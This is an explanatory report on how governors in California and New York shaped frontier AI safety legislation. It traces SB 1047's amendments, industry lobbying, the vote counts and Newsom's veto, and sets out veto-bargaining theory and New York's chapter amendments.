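# Governors as veto players on frontier AI safety bills

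## How a governor can block or rewrite a bill

Between 2024 and 2026 the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed bills requiring developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to guard against catastrophic harm. A state bill goes to the governor before it can become law. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change it. JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. AI companies lobbied legislators as well as governors, so a provision missing from a final law may have been removed either in the legislature or during the governor's review.

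### What the bills require, and why states passed them

The bills cover frontier models, the most capable AI models, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and, under the enacted laws, take in more than $500 million a year. A developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within a deadline. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and large developers there also pay assessments that fund the oversight. Stricter bills may also require an independent audit, in which an outside party checks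 whether the developer follows its framework or the law, protect whistleblowers, or ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

Congress has passed no comparable statute. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said the states had to lead "in the absence of any kind of real leadership out of Washington", the public radio station WRVO reported in *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence*. She added that an executive order from President Trump against state AI regulation had complicated matters. The order is part of a wider push for preemption, which is federal action that displaces state law or stops states from making it. Until preemption succeeds, a single large state can bind companies that do business across the country. Passing a bill is also easier in California and New York than in Washington, because one party controls both houses and the governorship in each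 state.

### California: a deadline and a dead letter

Article IV, section 10 of California's constitution, which Justia's *California Constitution* reproduces, gives the governor 12 days to sign a bill or return it with objections. The governor has longer for bills passed at the end of a session. In an even-numbered year, the legislature must finish its ordinary bills by 31 August, and the governor has until 30 September to act on them. In an odd-numbered year, the governor has 30 days from the start of the recess, which made 13 October the deadline in 2025. A bill that the governor neither signs nor returns becomes law.

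A vetoed bill goes back to the house where it started. If two thirds of the full membership of each house (54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators) then vote to override the veto, the bill becomes law. The ban on passing bills after 31 August does not apply to override votes.

California's legislature has not overridden a veto for more than four decades. *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024), by a Sacramento lobbyist who tallies bill actions, dates the last override of a whole bill to July 1979, on a measure restricting insurance sales by bank holding companies. It dates the last override of any kind to February 1980, on a single spending item. By 2021 governors had issued 8,710 vetoes in a row without an override, according to a count by the state Senate's research office published in the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021). A shortage of votes cannot fully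 explain this, because Democrats won a two-thirds majority in the legislature in 2012 (Dayen, 2023) and still no veto was overridden. An override would need the legislature's leaders to join what CalMatters (2024), a California news site, called a "political mutiny".

In practice, sponsors of a vetoed bill come back the next session with a different one. In its count of Newsom's 2024 vetoes, CalMatters (2024) observed that lawmakers often tailor the second attempt to avoid another veto.

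### New York: the governor sets the calendar

On paper, New York's rules look much the same. Article IV, section 7 of the state constitution (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*) gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back. Two thirds of the members elected to each house can override a veto. If the governor does nothing within the ten days, the bill becomes law. After the legislature's final adjournment, however, the governor has thirty days, and a bill the governor hasn't signed by then fails. These "pocket vetoes" are uncommon. City & State's *Hochul issues rare pocket veto* (2025) counted three by Hochul since she took office in 2021.

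The important difference between the text and practice is when the ten days begin. The legislature passes hundreds of bills by early June but does not send them to the governor at once. *The Bill Passed*, by the government reform group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor's office "calls up" batches when it is ready for them. The most contentious bills usually come last, in December. The chambers' own rules set delivery deadlines, but a senator who sponsors a bill may ask to hold it back, and sponsors generally do so until the governor wants it. The governor therefore gets about six months to hear from supporters and opponents, and chooses when the ten days begin. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December.

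During those six months, the governor can also rewrite a bill by negotiating a chapter amendment, a later bill that changes a newly signed law. Legislators agree to the changes in exchange for the governor's signature. The governor, the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues a memo outlining the changes, and the legislature passes the amending bill the next year, mostly between January and March. Until then, the original text is the law. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* describes the deal as a handshake agreement with no legal force, though the group knew of no case of anyone breaking one.

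Governors once used chapter amendments mainly to correct drafting errors. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. They describe a substantial change to the LLC Transparency Act of 2023, which would have put the true owners of limited liability companies in a public database. After a real estate lobby objected, Hochul's office got the public database removed in closed talks, so that only law enforcement and regulators would have access to the information. Reinvent Albany, which had campaigned for the bill, said it would have preferred a veto. The Senate sponsor, Brad Hoylman-Sigal, disagreed, arguing that an amended law advances the issue and that a legislator can return to it later. Sponsors mostly take his view, partly because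 they can still announce that their bill passed.

Bragg and Mellins also report that for most of fifty years, a Republican state Senate stopped bills that business groups disliked. After Democrats took the chamber in 2019, those groups turned to the governor. A good deal of lobbying in New York therefore now happens after the legislature has voted, which makes it hard to treat lobbying and the veto as rival explanations.

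Overrides are no more of a threat in Albany than in Sacramento. *New York and the Veto–Proof Legislature*, by the political scientist Gerald Benjamin in Gotham Gazette, found none between 1872 and 1976, and the last successful override it records was in 2006, over budget items. Democrats won 41 of the 63 Senate seats in 2024, one short of two thirds, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Legislature*. The missing vote cannot be the main obstacle, because about 60 of the bills Hochul vetoed in 2025 had passed unanimously. Legislators talk more about retaliation. The Assembly speaker, Carl Heastie, called overrides "nuclear options" in an interview reported by City & State (2024), and Richard Gottfried, who sat in the Assembly for 52 years, told Bragg and Mellins that any governor has "bigger bombs" than the legislature. The governor's strongest means of retaliation is the annual budget, over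 which the governor has more power than the legislature.

### How often governors refuse bills

| Governor and year | Signed | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom, 2024 | 1,017 | 189 | 15.7% |
| Newsom, 2025 | 794 | 123 | 13.4% |
| Hochul, 2025 | 713 | 140 | 16.4% |

Newsom's figures come from *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (Micheli, 2024) and *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (Micheli, 2025), and Hochul's come from *Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures* (City & State, 2025). Newsom's veto rates in both years were typical for California, where the average over the past decade was 15%. Both governors vetoed bills at well above the national rate, which MultiState (2026) calculated as 4.4% of the bills that reached governors in the 2025–2026 sessions.

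The veto rate understates Hochul's influence over legislation because it leaves out the bills she signed on the condition that they be amended. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) counted 228 bills that she vetoed or negotiated amendments to, or 27% of the bills passed that year. She vetoed 140 of them, and the other 88 became law in amended form.

These rates are a weak guide to any one contested bill, because most bills are minor and few people oppose them. The political scientist Charles Cameron describes the same pattern for presidents in his essay *The Presidential Veto*. Between 1945 and 1992, they vetoed about 2% of all enactments, but as many as 20% of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. A frontier AI bill that large companies oppose runs a higher risk than one in seven, but the totals don't show how much higher.

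### Bargaining in the shadow of a veto

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines a veto player as any individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the law. A state bill normally has three veto players, the two houses and the governor. The new laws that all three prefer to the existing situation form the "winset of the status quo", and the further apart the players' preferences are, the smaller the winset. The agenda setter, who makes the take-it-or-leave-it proposal, can pick the law in the winset that he or she likes best.

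Cameron studies the bargaining that results. He distinguishes the veto power from actual vetoes. If legislators know exactly what the executive will accept, they write the bill to fit and no veto takes place, although the power has changed the law. A veto requires disagreement and some uncertainty, usually about the executive's preferences. The one exception he allows is the "blame game" veto, where legislators send up a popular bill so that refusing it will hurt the executive politically. Veto bargaining, in this sense, is negotiation over a bill's content in which the power to refuse the bill gives the executive influence, whether or not a veto follows.

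Suppose we rate the strictness of bills from 0, which is no law, to 100. The legislature's ideal bill is at 80 and the governor's is at 30, and each prefers outcomes closer to its ideal. Having no law is 30 points from the governor's ideal, so she will sign any bill up to 60, which is equally far from it, and veto anything stricter. A legislature that knows this will send her a bill at 60, because she would veto one at 80 and leave it with no law. The threat of a veto has then weakened the bill by 20 points, although the public record shows only that she signed it.

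The legislature may not know the governor's ideal. Suppose she says it is 20, in which case she would veto anything above 40. If legislators think there is a one-half chance that she is telling the truth, a bill at 60 gives them an even chance of ending up 20 or 80 points from their own ideal, an average of 50. A bill at 40 leaves them 40 points away for certain, so they send that. If her ideal was actually 30, the bluff has brought the law 20 points closer to it. If legislators think the chance is only one in five, they expect to do better by sending 60 (an average loss of 32 against 40), but one time in five she will veto it.

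Chapter amendments change the outcome because they let the governor make the final proposal. Using the original numbers, suppose a New York legislature passes its bill at 80, and the governor offers to sign if the legislature will amend the law down to 30, the governor's own ideal. Legislators are better off accepting, since they would otherwise get 0. With the same preferences on both sides, California's procedure yields 60.

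This is a best case for the governor because it assumes that a veto does her no political harm. If vetoing a popular bill hurts her as much as moving policy 25 points further from her ideal, a veto leaves her the equivalent of 55 points from her ideal, while signing the bill at 80 leaves her only 50 points away. The legislature can then ignore her veto threat. The example also puts audits, penalties and reporting deadlines on a single scale, but in real negotiations the two sides can trade one for another.

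Research on governors in particular seems to rate their power lower. In *The Power of American Governors: Winning on Budgets and Losing on Policy*, Kousser and Phillips argue that a governor has less formal power than the most junior legislator in many parts of lawmaking. Their earlier paper, *The Roots of Executive Power* (2007), compares budget negotiations to a "staring match", which they distinguish from the take-it-or-leave-it model. A state must have a budget, so one side eventually has to give in, but it can go without an AI law indefinitely. That hurts a governor who wants a new policy and cannot make the legislature pass it, but it helps one who wants less than the legislature does, and frontier AI bills began with legislators.

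### What would count as evidence

A governor can block a frontier AI bill, rewrite it through negotiation, or influence it through anticipated reaction, where lawmakers write the bill to suit what they expect the governor to accept. Blocking is easy to observe because the governor vetoes a bill that passed and no override follows. Comparing the text that passed with the text that took effect reveals rewriting, provided that the changes came out of talks with the governor. Anticipated reaction is much harder to detect. A sponsor who drops a clause in June for fear of a September veto may describe the change as a response to feedback, and a clause may also be dropped because of company lobbying or a committee chair. Convincing evidence would be a sponsor's own statement, a draft that follows an earlier veto message point by point, or a clause that survived in a state where the governor had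 no objection to it.

Here, a stage decided an outcome if the outcome would have been different had that stage alone gone the other way. More than one stage can pass this test. If a bill narrowly clears the legislature and the governor vetoes it, the veto decided that there is no law, and a lost floor vote would have had the same result earlier. The answer can also depend on which outcome is in question, since a governor may decide what a law contains without deciding whether there is one. When sponsors anticipate the governor's reaction, the test applies to the governor's known position, which decided the fate of a clause if the sponsors would have kept the clause for a governor they expected to accept it.

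Four pressures could plausibly influence a governor's decision. Each either shifts the governor's ideal point on the scale or changes how much the governor loses by vetoing a bill.

Career ambition is the motive reporters raise most readily. Term limits barred Newsom from running again in 2026, and LAist's *Which of these 2025 bills will Gavin Newsom sign?* (2025) raised the question of whether he would veto more bills to look moderate as his attention turned to national politics. Hochul faced New York's voters for re-election in 2026. If ambition matters, a governor's position should change when the audience or the electoral calendar does. A high veto count is not evidence of ambition because, according to Dayen, California governors had vetoed at least 10% of bills every year since 2004 except 2021, whatever their plans.

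Donations from the AI industry are a second possibility. A donation alone is weak evidence, because companies give to people who are likely to win anyway. Stronger evidence would be a governor who reversed an earlier position soon after a contribution and adopted the donor's requested wording. The effect of a state's economic stake should show up in a comparison between states. California is home to most of the leading developers and Illinois to hardly any, so a governor who is protecting local jobs and tax revenue has more reason to weaken a bill in California than in Illinois. A president or members of Congress may also urge a governor to refuse a bill or threaten the state with preemption. A shift in the governor's position afterward would suggest that the pressure worked, though it can also backfire if a governor gains at home by defying Washington.

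Governors publish their reasons in veto messages and signing memos, and these are worth testing too. About half of Hochul's 2025 vetoes cited a lack of money, New York Focus reported. A stated reason is more credible if the governor later signs a bill that fixes the problem she named, and less credible if she finds a new objection. The pressures on a governor are hard to separate within a single decision, since one company can be a donor, a large employer and an ally of the White House at once. It helps more to compare the same governor's decisions on two bills a year apart, or different governors' decisions on nearly the same text.

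## SB 1047 in the California legislature

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, after ten rounds of amendment. Companies that opposed the bill therefore had more than six months to lobby legislators before it reached the governor. The changes to the text are a better measure of their success than the money they spent.

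### What Wiener proposed

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the version of 20 March, six weeks after the bill's introduction. That version placed duties on developers of powerful models and on the companies that supply the computing power to train them. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee developers, who would certify their compliance every year. The bill also called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers without access to large machines.

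The definition of a covered model took longer to settle. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill required third-party audits and applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The models also had to use more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) in training. Wiener was concerned about mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

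The bill required the developer of such a model to write a safety and security protocol, including enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. The developer would also have needed the ability to shut the model down completely, as Pluribus News reported, and would have had 72 hours to tell the state about a safety incident. Employees who reported dangers would have gained legal protection. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to check their customers' identities, and both they and the developers would have had to charge uniform prices.

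Under the bill, the attorney general could sue a developer for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. A court could order the developer to shut down a model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers would have made their annual certifications under penalty of perjury.

The bill cleared three Senate committees with no votes against it and passed the full chamber 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Half of the bill's ten amendments date from this period, but the new office, the annual certification and the duties on computing clusters survived them. The Assembly made the serious cuts in August.

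### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. On 7 August, her committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it considers together in one sitting and can block from reaching the floor.

Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It had spent months drafting its own safety framework, and found many ambiguities the first time it applied the framework to a product launch. Anthropic argued that if the people who wrote the rules could not say exactly what they required, a new state office with no experience building frontier models would probably do worse, and its mistakes would be binding.

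Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own framework, and the state would punish dishonesty about the framework but not regulate its contents. If a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the law doesn't hold laptop makers liable in this way, but argued that they have no realistic means of preventing misuse, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse.

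Liability is a strong incentive for a company that expects to be caught and can afford to pay, but a catastrophe on the scale the bill described might bankrupt the developer before the victims were compensated. That weakens the argument, and it is partly why audits and inspections exist. Still, the letter was unusually useful to a sponsor because it named section numbers and stated Anthropic's terms. Anthropic committed to supporting the bill if Wiener made all of its changes, and said it might or might not do so if he made only some.

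### The August amendments

The Appropriations Committee released the bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, with amendments. Nathan Calvin listed the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill. The table compares his list with Anthropic's requests.

| Provision | Before August | Anthropic's request | After the amendments |
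|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the framework | As requested |
| Penalties before harm | Allowed | Only for a missing, unused or misrepresented framework, or an imminent catastrophe | Only for actual harm or imminent risk |
| Frontier Model Division | New state office | Abolish | Abolished, with its main duties moved to an existing agency |
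| Perjury | Applied to certifications | Delete | Deleted |
| Uniform pricing | Required | Delete | Deleted |
| Modifying another developer's model | No permanent cost threshold | Duties begin at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Duties begin at $10 million |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Delete | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
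| Whistleblower protection | Broad, including contractors | Narrower subjects, employees only | Contractors' duties eased, the rest mostly kept |

Wiener seems to have conceded more on financial penalties than Anthropic wanted. The company would have let the state punish a developer that published no framework, or lied about one, without waiting for harm. Under the amended bill, as Calvin describes it, such a developer would face a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop or correct a violation, before any harm occurred. The bill no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion as orders a court might issue, but none of the changes Calvin lists removed the developer's duty to be able to shut down its model.

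The Frontier Model Division was dropped from the bill, and much of its work moved to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would adjust the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors. Anthropic had wanted the agency to have only the power to raise the threshold. The Board of Frontier Models remained to supervise the agency's work under the bill, and grew from five members to nine, with added expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

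Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and alter, also had objections. A startup that fine-tunes a published model, or trains it further for its own purposes, might have become a "developer" with all the duties of the company that built it. The $10 million threshold removed that risk for nearly everyone, and no agency could lower it. Anthropic's formula would have been looser for the most expensive models. If the original cost $500 million, a company could have spent up to $50 million on modifications before the duties applied. Calvin also describes a clarification that the original developer would be responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

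Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Optional guidance for auditors became binding rules, and the attorney general could seek penalties against an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the findings. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and audit reports instead of only sending them to the state. Anthropic had asked for published frameworks. Calvin also notes that the exemption for harms caused with publicly available information now applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably access that information. A model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would therefore fall under the bill.

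Anthropic was responsible for many of the amendments, but not all. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported Wiener as saying that they took the company's concerns into account. Calvin attributes the removal of uniform pricing to startups and larger companies generally, and the removal of the new office to people who feared excessive overhead. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". The company added that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign the bill. It still objected to the injunctions and the audits, among other things. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, and Anthropic worried that this could bring back the enforcement before harm that Wiener had just cut.

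Judging by what Wiener and Anthropic wrote and said at the time, lobbying of the legislature explains the August cuts better than anticipation of a veto does. Wiener attributed the cuts to a company's objections, and Newsom's office said only that he would judge the bill on its merits if it reached him. A sponsor who expects a veto does have a strong reason to win over a leading company first, and Anthropic's second letter, addressed to Newsom and written "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision", was certainly useful to Wiener. But there is little evidence that he made the concessions because he expected a veto.

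### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic was unusual in bargaining over the text of SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no large technology company publicly supported the bill. An Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless Wiener amended the bill, and Meta as having "concerns". Three trade associations, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it. Every major AI developer, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to an association that did, although member companies may not have shared their association's position. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct*.

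The opponents' public case was mostly about California's economy. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and the incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders warned in a letter that its vague language could "kill California tech", Local News Matters reported. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted less investment and a weaker American position in AI. These warnings were hard to reconcile with the bill's threshold of $100 million per model, which Anthropic thought would largely exempt smaller companies. The concern about fine-tuning was better founded, and the August amendments largely addressed it.

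Opponents had much less to say about the bill's whistleblower protections. Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned them in long letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Anthropic objected to them in detail but won few concessions.

Supporters of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety; Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill; and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company himself. Leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill once it was on its way to the governor.

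### What the spending reports can and cannot show

Google and Facebook's parent company, Meta, together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California from January through June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. The total covers lobbying of the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies on dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. Judging by the quarterly average that CalMatters calculated from state records, Google spent roughly $522,000 of it, which leaves about $275,000 for Meta.

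Google's spending then jumped to $10.7 million between July and September, the quarter in which SB 1047 passed and Newsom vetoed it. Nearly all of the increase came from $9.75 million that Google gave to two groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association ($7 million) and the California Taxpayers Association ($2.75 million), which ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news. The remaining $950,000 or so covered more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies, so it is a rough ceiling on what Google spent on SB 1047 in those three months. The real figure was probably far lower. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's effort against his bill in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place more online and on social media.

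The lobbying filings do not show how much money was aimed at legislators and how much at Newsom. A company reports its total spending for the quarter and lists the bills and offices it lobbied, without assigning an amount to each. Amazon's entry in California Target Book's *California Legislature · 2023-2024 Regular Session* lists SB 1047 under both "Governors Office" and "Legislature", without dividing the spending between them. The same is true of the California Chamber of Commerce, which spent just under $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2024 on more than 100 bills and several agencies, according to KQED.

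Whatever the companies spent on the bill through the end of June probably went mainly toward influencing legislators, because the bill was still moving through the legislature. Third-quarter spending can't be split between legislators and Newsom, because the quarter includes both the final votes in August and all of September, when Newsom was deciding. Google also gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, but the legislature had been out of session for two weeks by then. The recipients included Wicks, who had voted for SB 1047.

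### The votes, and the votes for an override

The California State Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the roll call in its *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Reports published that day gave the count as 41 to 9, and later ones gave 49 to 15. Passage takes 41 votes, a majority of the 80 seats, so the 41 to 9 count may have been taken before every member had voted. The 49 to 15 count has the same total as the official one, 64 votes, but puts one more member in favor and one fewer against. The Journal records vote changes on other bills that day but none on SB 1047.

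The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had amended the bill, and on 29 August it accepted the changes by 30 votes to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote in May, even though the bill had become milder. The concessions won a cautious letter from Anthropic, but they did not quiet the rest of the industry or stop senators from turning against the bill. Support fell by only two votes, however, so many of the new opponents probably had not voted in May.

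An override required 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill's final passage votes were three above that threshold in the Senate and six below it in the Assembly.

Of the 62 Democrats in the Assembly, 46 voted for the bill, seven voted against it, and nine did not vote, including two who were away sick. Two Republicans also voted for it. If six of the nine Democrats who did not vote had supported the bill, it would have had a two-thirds majority without any opponent changing their vote.

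In practice, the bill's supporters were far from having the Assembly votes to override the veto. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, since the thresholds for passage and override both count all 80 seats, and it is a less conspicuous way to oppose a colleague's bill. Wiener also could not have relied on all 48 members who voted for the bill. Democrats who supported it in August lost some goodwill with technology companies, but voting to override meant publicly breaking with a governor of their own party, which the legislature had avoided since 1980. Neither house voted on an override after the veto.

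Lobbying changed the bill substantially but did not come close to defeating it in the legislature. Opponents got the proposed state regulator removed, along with most penalties that could apply before harm occurred. The bill would have failed in the Assembly only if at least eight of its 48 supporters had withdrawn, and no committee in either house voted it down. If Newsom had signed the text that reached him on 9 September, California would have required the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits and maintain a shutdown capability, and its attorney general could have gone to court before a disaster happened.

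## Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline to decide on it. Industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities had lobbied his office heavily that month, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. The main reasons in his veto message differed from the worries he had voiced on stage twelve days earlier, and many of the bill's supporters thought the message was a pretext.

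### From passage to veto

Appeals to Newsom began while the bill was still in the Assembly. On 7 August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) told him and the leaders of both houses that the bill was "the bare minimum for effective regulation" of AI. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked him to veto the bill. A coalition made the same request in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), arguing that large language models posed no existential threat but that the damage to California's economy was "all too real". On 30 August, the day after the final vote, SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, warned that the law would lead innovators to "consider doing business elsewhere".

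Newsom gave his clearest hints on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. He said of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He worried about a "chilling effect" on the technology's development, and said that signing the wrong bills over a few years could profoundly affect the state's competitiveness. He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". During the appearance, he also signed several bills against deceptive altered content.

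Newsom also spoke of "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Backstage, he had listened to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing. He said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system", and that with a bill like that the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". Taken literally, this means that lobbying the governor in the final days could decide the outcome, but the remark also suited a governor who wanted both sides to believe he was still listening.

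On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency services office to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure. The California Governor's Office (2024) said these included threats that could cause mass casualties. Newsom told the office to assess risks to water providers in the coming year and risks to the communications sector shortly afterward. He also enlisted several experts to help design new rules, among them Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

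### The veto message

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to SB 1047's approach. His first objection was that the bill used size (a training cost above $100 million and a computing threshold) to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might turn out to be at least as dangerous.

This objection has some merit. A model trained only on biological data could cost far less than a general chatbot and be more useful to someone designing a pathogen. Training also gets cheaper over time. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, matching a $100 million model from 2024 would cost $12.5 million in 2027, and the newer model would fall outside the bill. A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold, but models costing less than $100 million would still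 have been exempt. The NetChoice coalition objected even to this limited power, because companies would not know which models the agency might cover.

Newsom also thought that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That is a reason to have no law only if the law would make people less careful, and he offered no evidence that it would. His objection also applies to any other law that addresses part of a danger, including the AI bills he signed that month. Michael Cohen, a critic of the veto quoted in the newsletter TheZvi, suggested starting with rules for the bigger models and extending them later.

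Newsom also objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. A news report that TheZvi quoted said smaller models sometimes handle data on electrical grids and medical records, while bigger ones may be answering customer service questions.

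This argument is good for medical errors or discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends on how a business uses the model, but much weaker for the disasters that SB 1047 addressed. The blog Astral Codex Ten imagined Meta releasing a model that al-Qaeda then adapts for terrorism. A rule about uses would apply to al-Qaeda, which would ignore it, and would not apply to Meta. TheZvi added that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so any precautions have to come before release.

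Mark Surman, the president of Firefox maker Mozilla, countered by comparing the bill to saying "you should never produce the raw materials" for something dangerous, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The disagreement depends on what a developer can do about misuse by strangers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who try to get around the refusals. If it publishes the weights, other people can undo the training. Surman's comparison is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones, although someone who thinks open models are more dangerous will see the same fact as a reason to regulate them.

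Newsom's last objection was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was drafting guidance on national security risks, and to risk studies under his executive order of September 2023. Waiting for better measurements is reasonable when they are being developed and the danger is not imminent. However, nobody can collect data on a catastrophe that has not happened, and Newsom had said that California should not wait for one. SB 1047 would also have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring developers to test their models and report safety incidents to the state.

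In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Wiener said that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill. Their expertise is a reason to take it seriously, but it does not provide the measurements of what models could do that Newsom was asking for.

Newsom did not mention the provisions on audits, shutdown, whistleblowers or the attorney general's powers, which companies had fought over all summer. He endorsed much of the bill's purpose, writing that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". He did not list changes that would win his signature.

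### Was the message a pretext?

Supporters of the bill mostly ignored Newsom's arguments about context and evidence and attacked his argument about model size. Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight relies on anonymous people who worked for the bill, wrote that the constituency for rejecting SB 1047 because it spared small models was "zero". TheZvi quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether a single person in California believed that this was Newsom's real reason. TheZvi's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, answered "Of course not" to his own question of whether a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign.

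The omission of small models seems unlikely to have been a decisive objection to SB 1047. Startups and investors wanted assurances that small developers would be exempt, and Wiener gave them some. The eight members of Congress complained that the bill neglected other dangers, but they meant misinformation and deepfakes, and they did not ask for the bill to cover cheaper models. Newsom had worried at Dreamforce about chilling the industry, and a bill that also covered small models would have chilled it more. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, whose heaviest duties also fall on the largest developers.

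The best defense of Newsom's position treats size and context as parts of one argument. If the state should regulate AI according to what people do with it, then a model's size is irrelevant. A small model that controls a power grid needs rules, even if a huge one that drafts emails does not. Someone who holds that view can say without contradiction that SB 1047 both went too far and left things out, though Wiener mocked the combination ("doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far"). Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, made the same basic case against the bill when he called it a "fundamental mistake" to regulate the technology instead of its harmful applications.

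Newsom also had reason to wait, because federal researchers were working on the problem and the legislature could pass another bill in 2025. Vetoing a good bill would set the state back perhaps a year, while the legislature would have to repair a bad law if he signed one. Waiting was sensible only if a serious accident within that year was unlikely. Supporters of the bill such as Nathan Calvin, who called the veto a "dangerous gamble", thought catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

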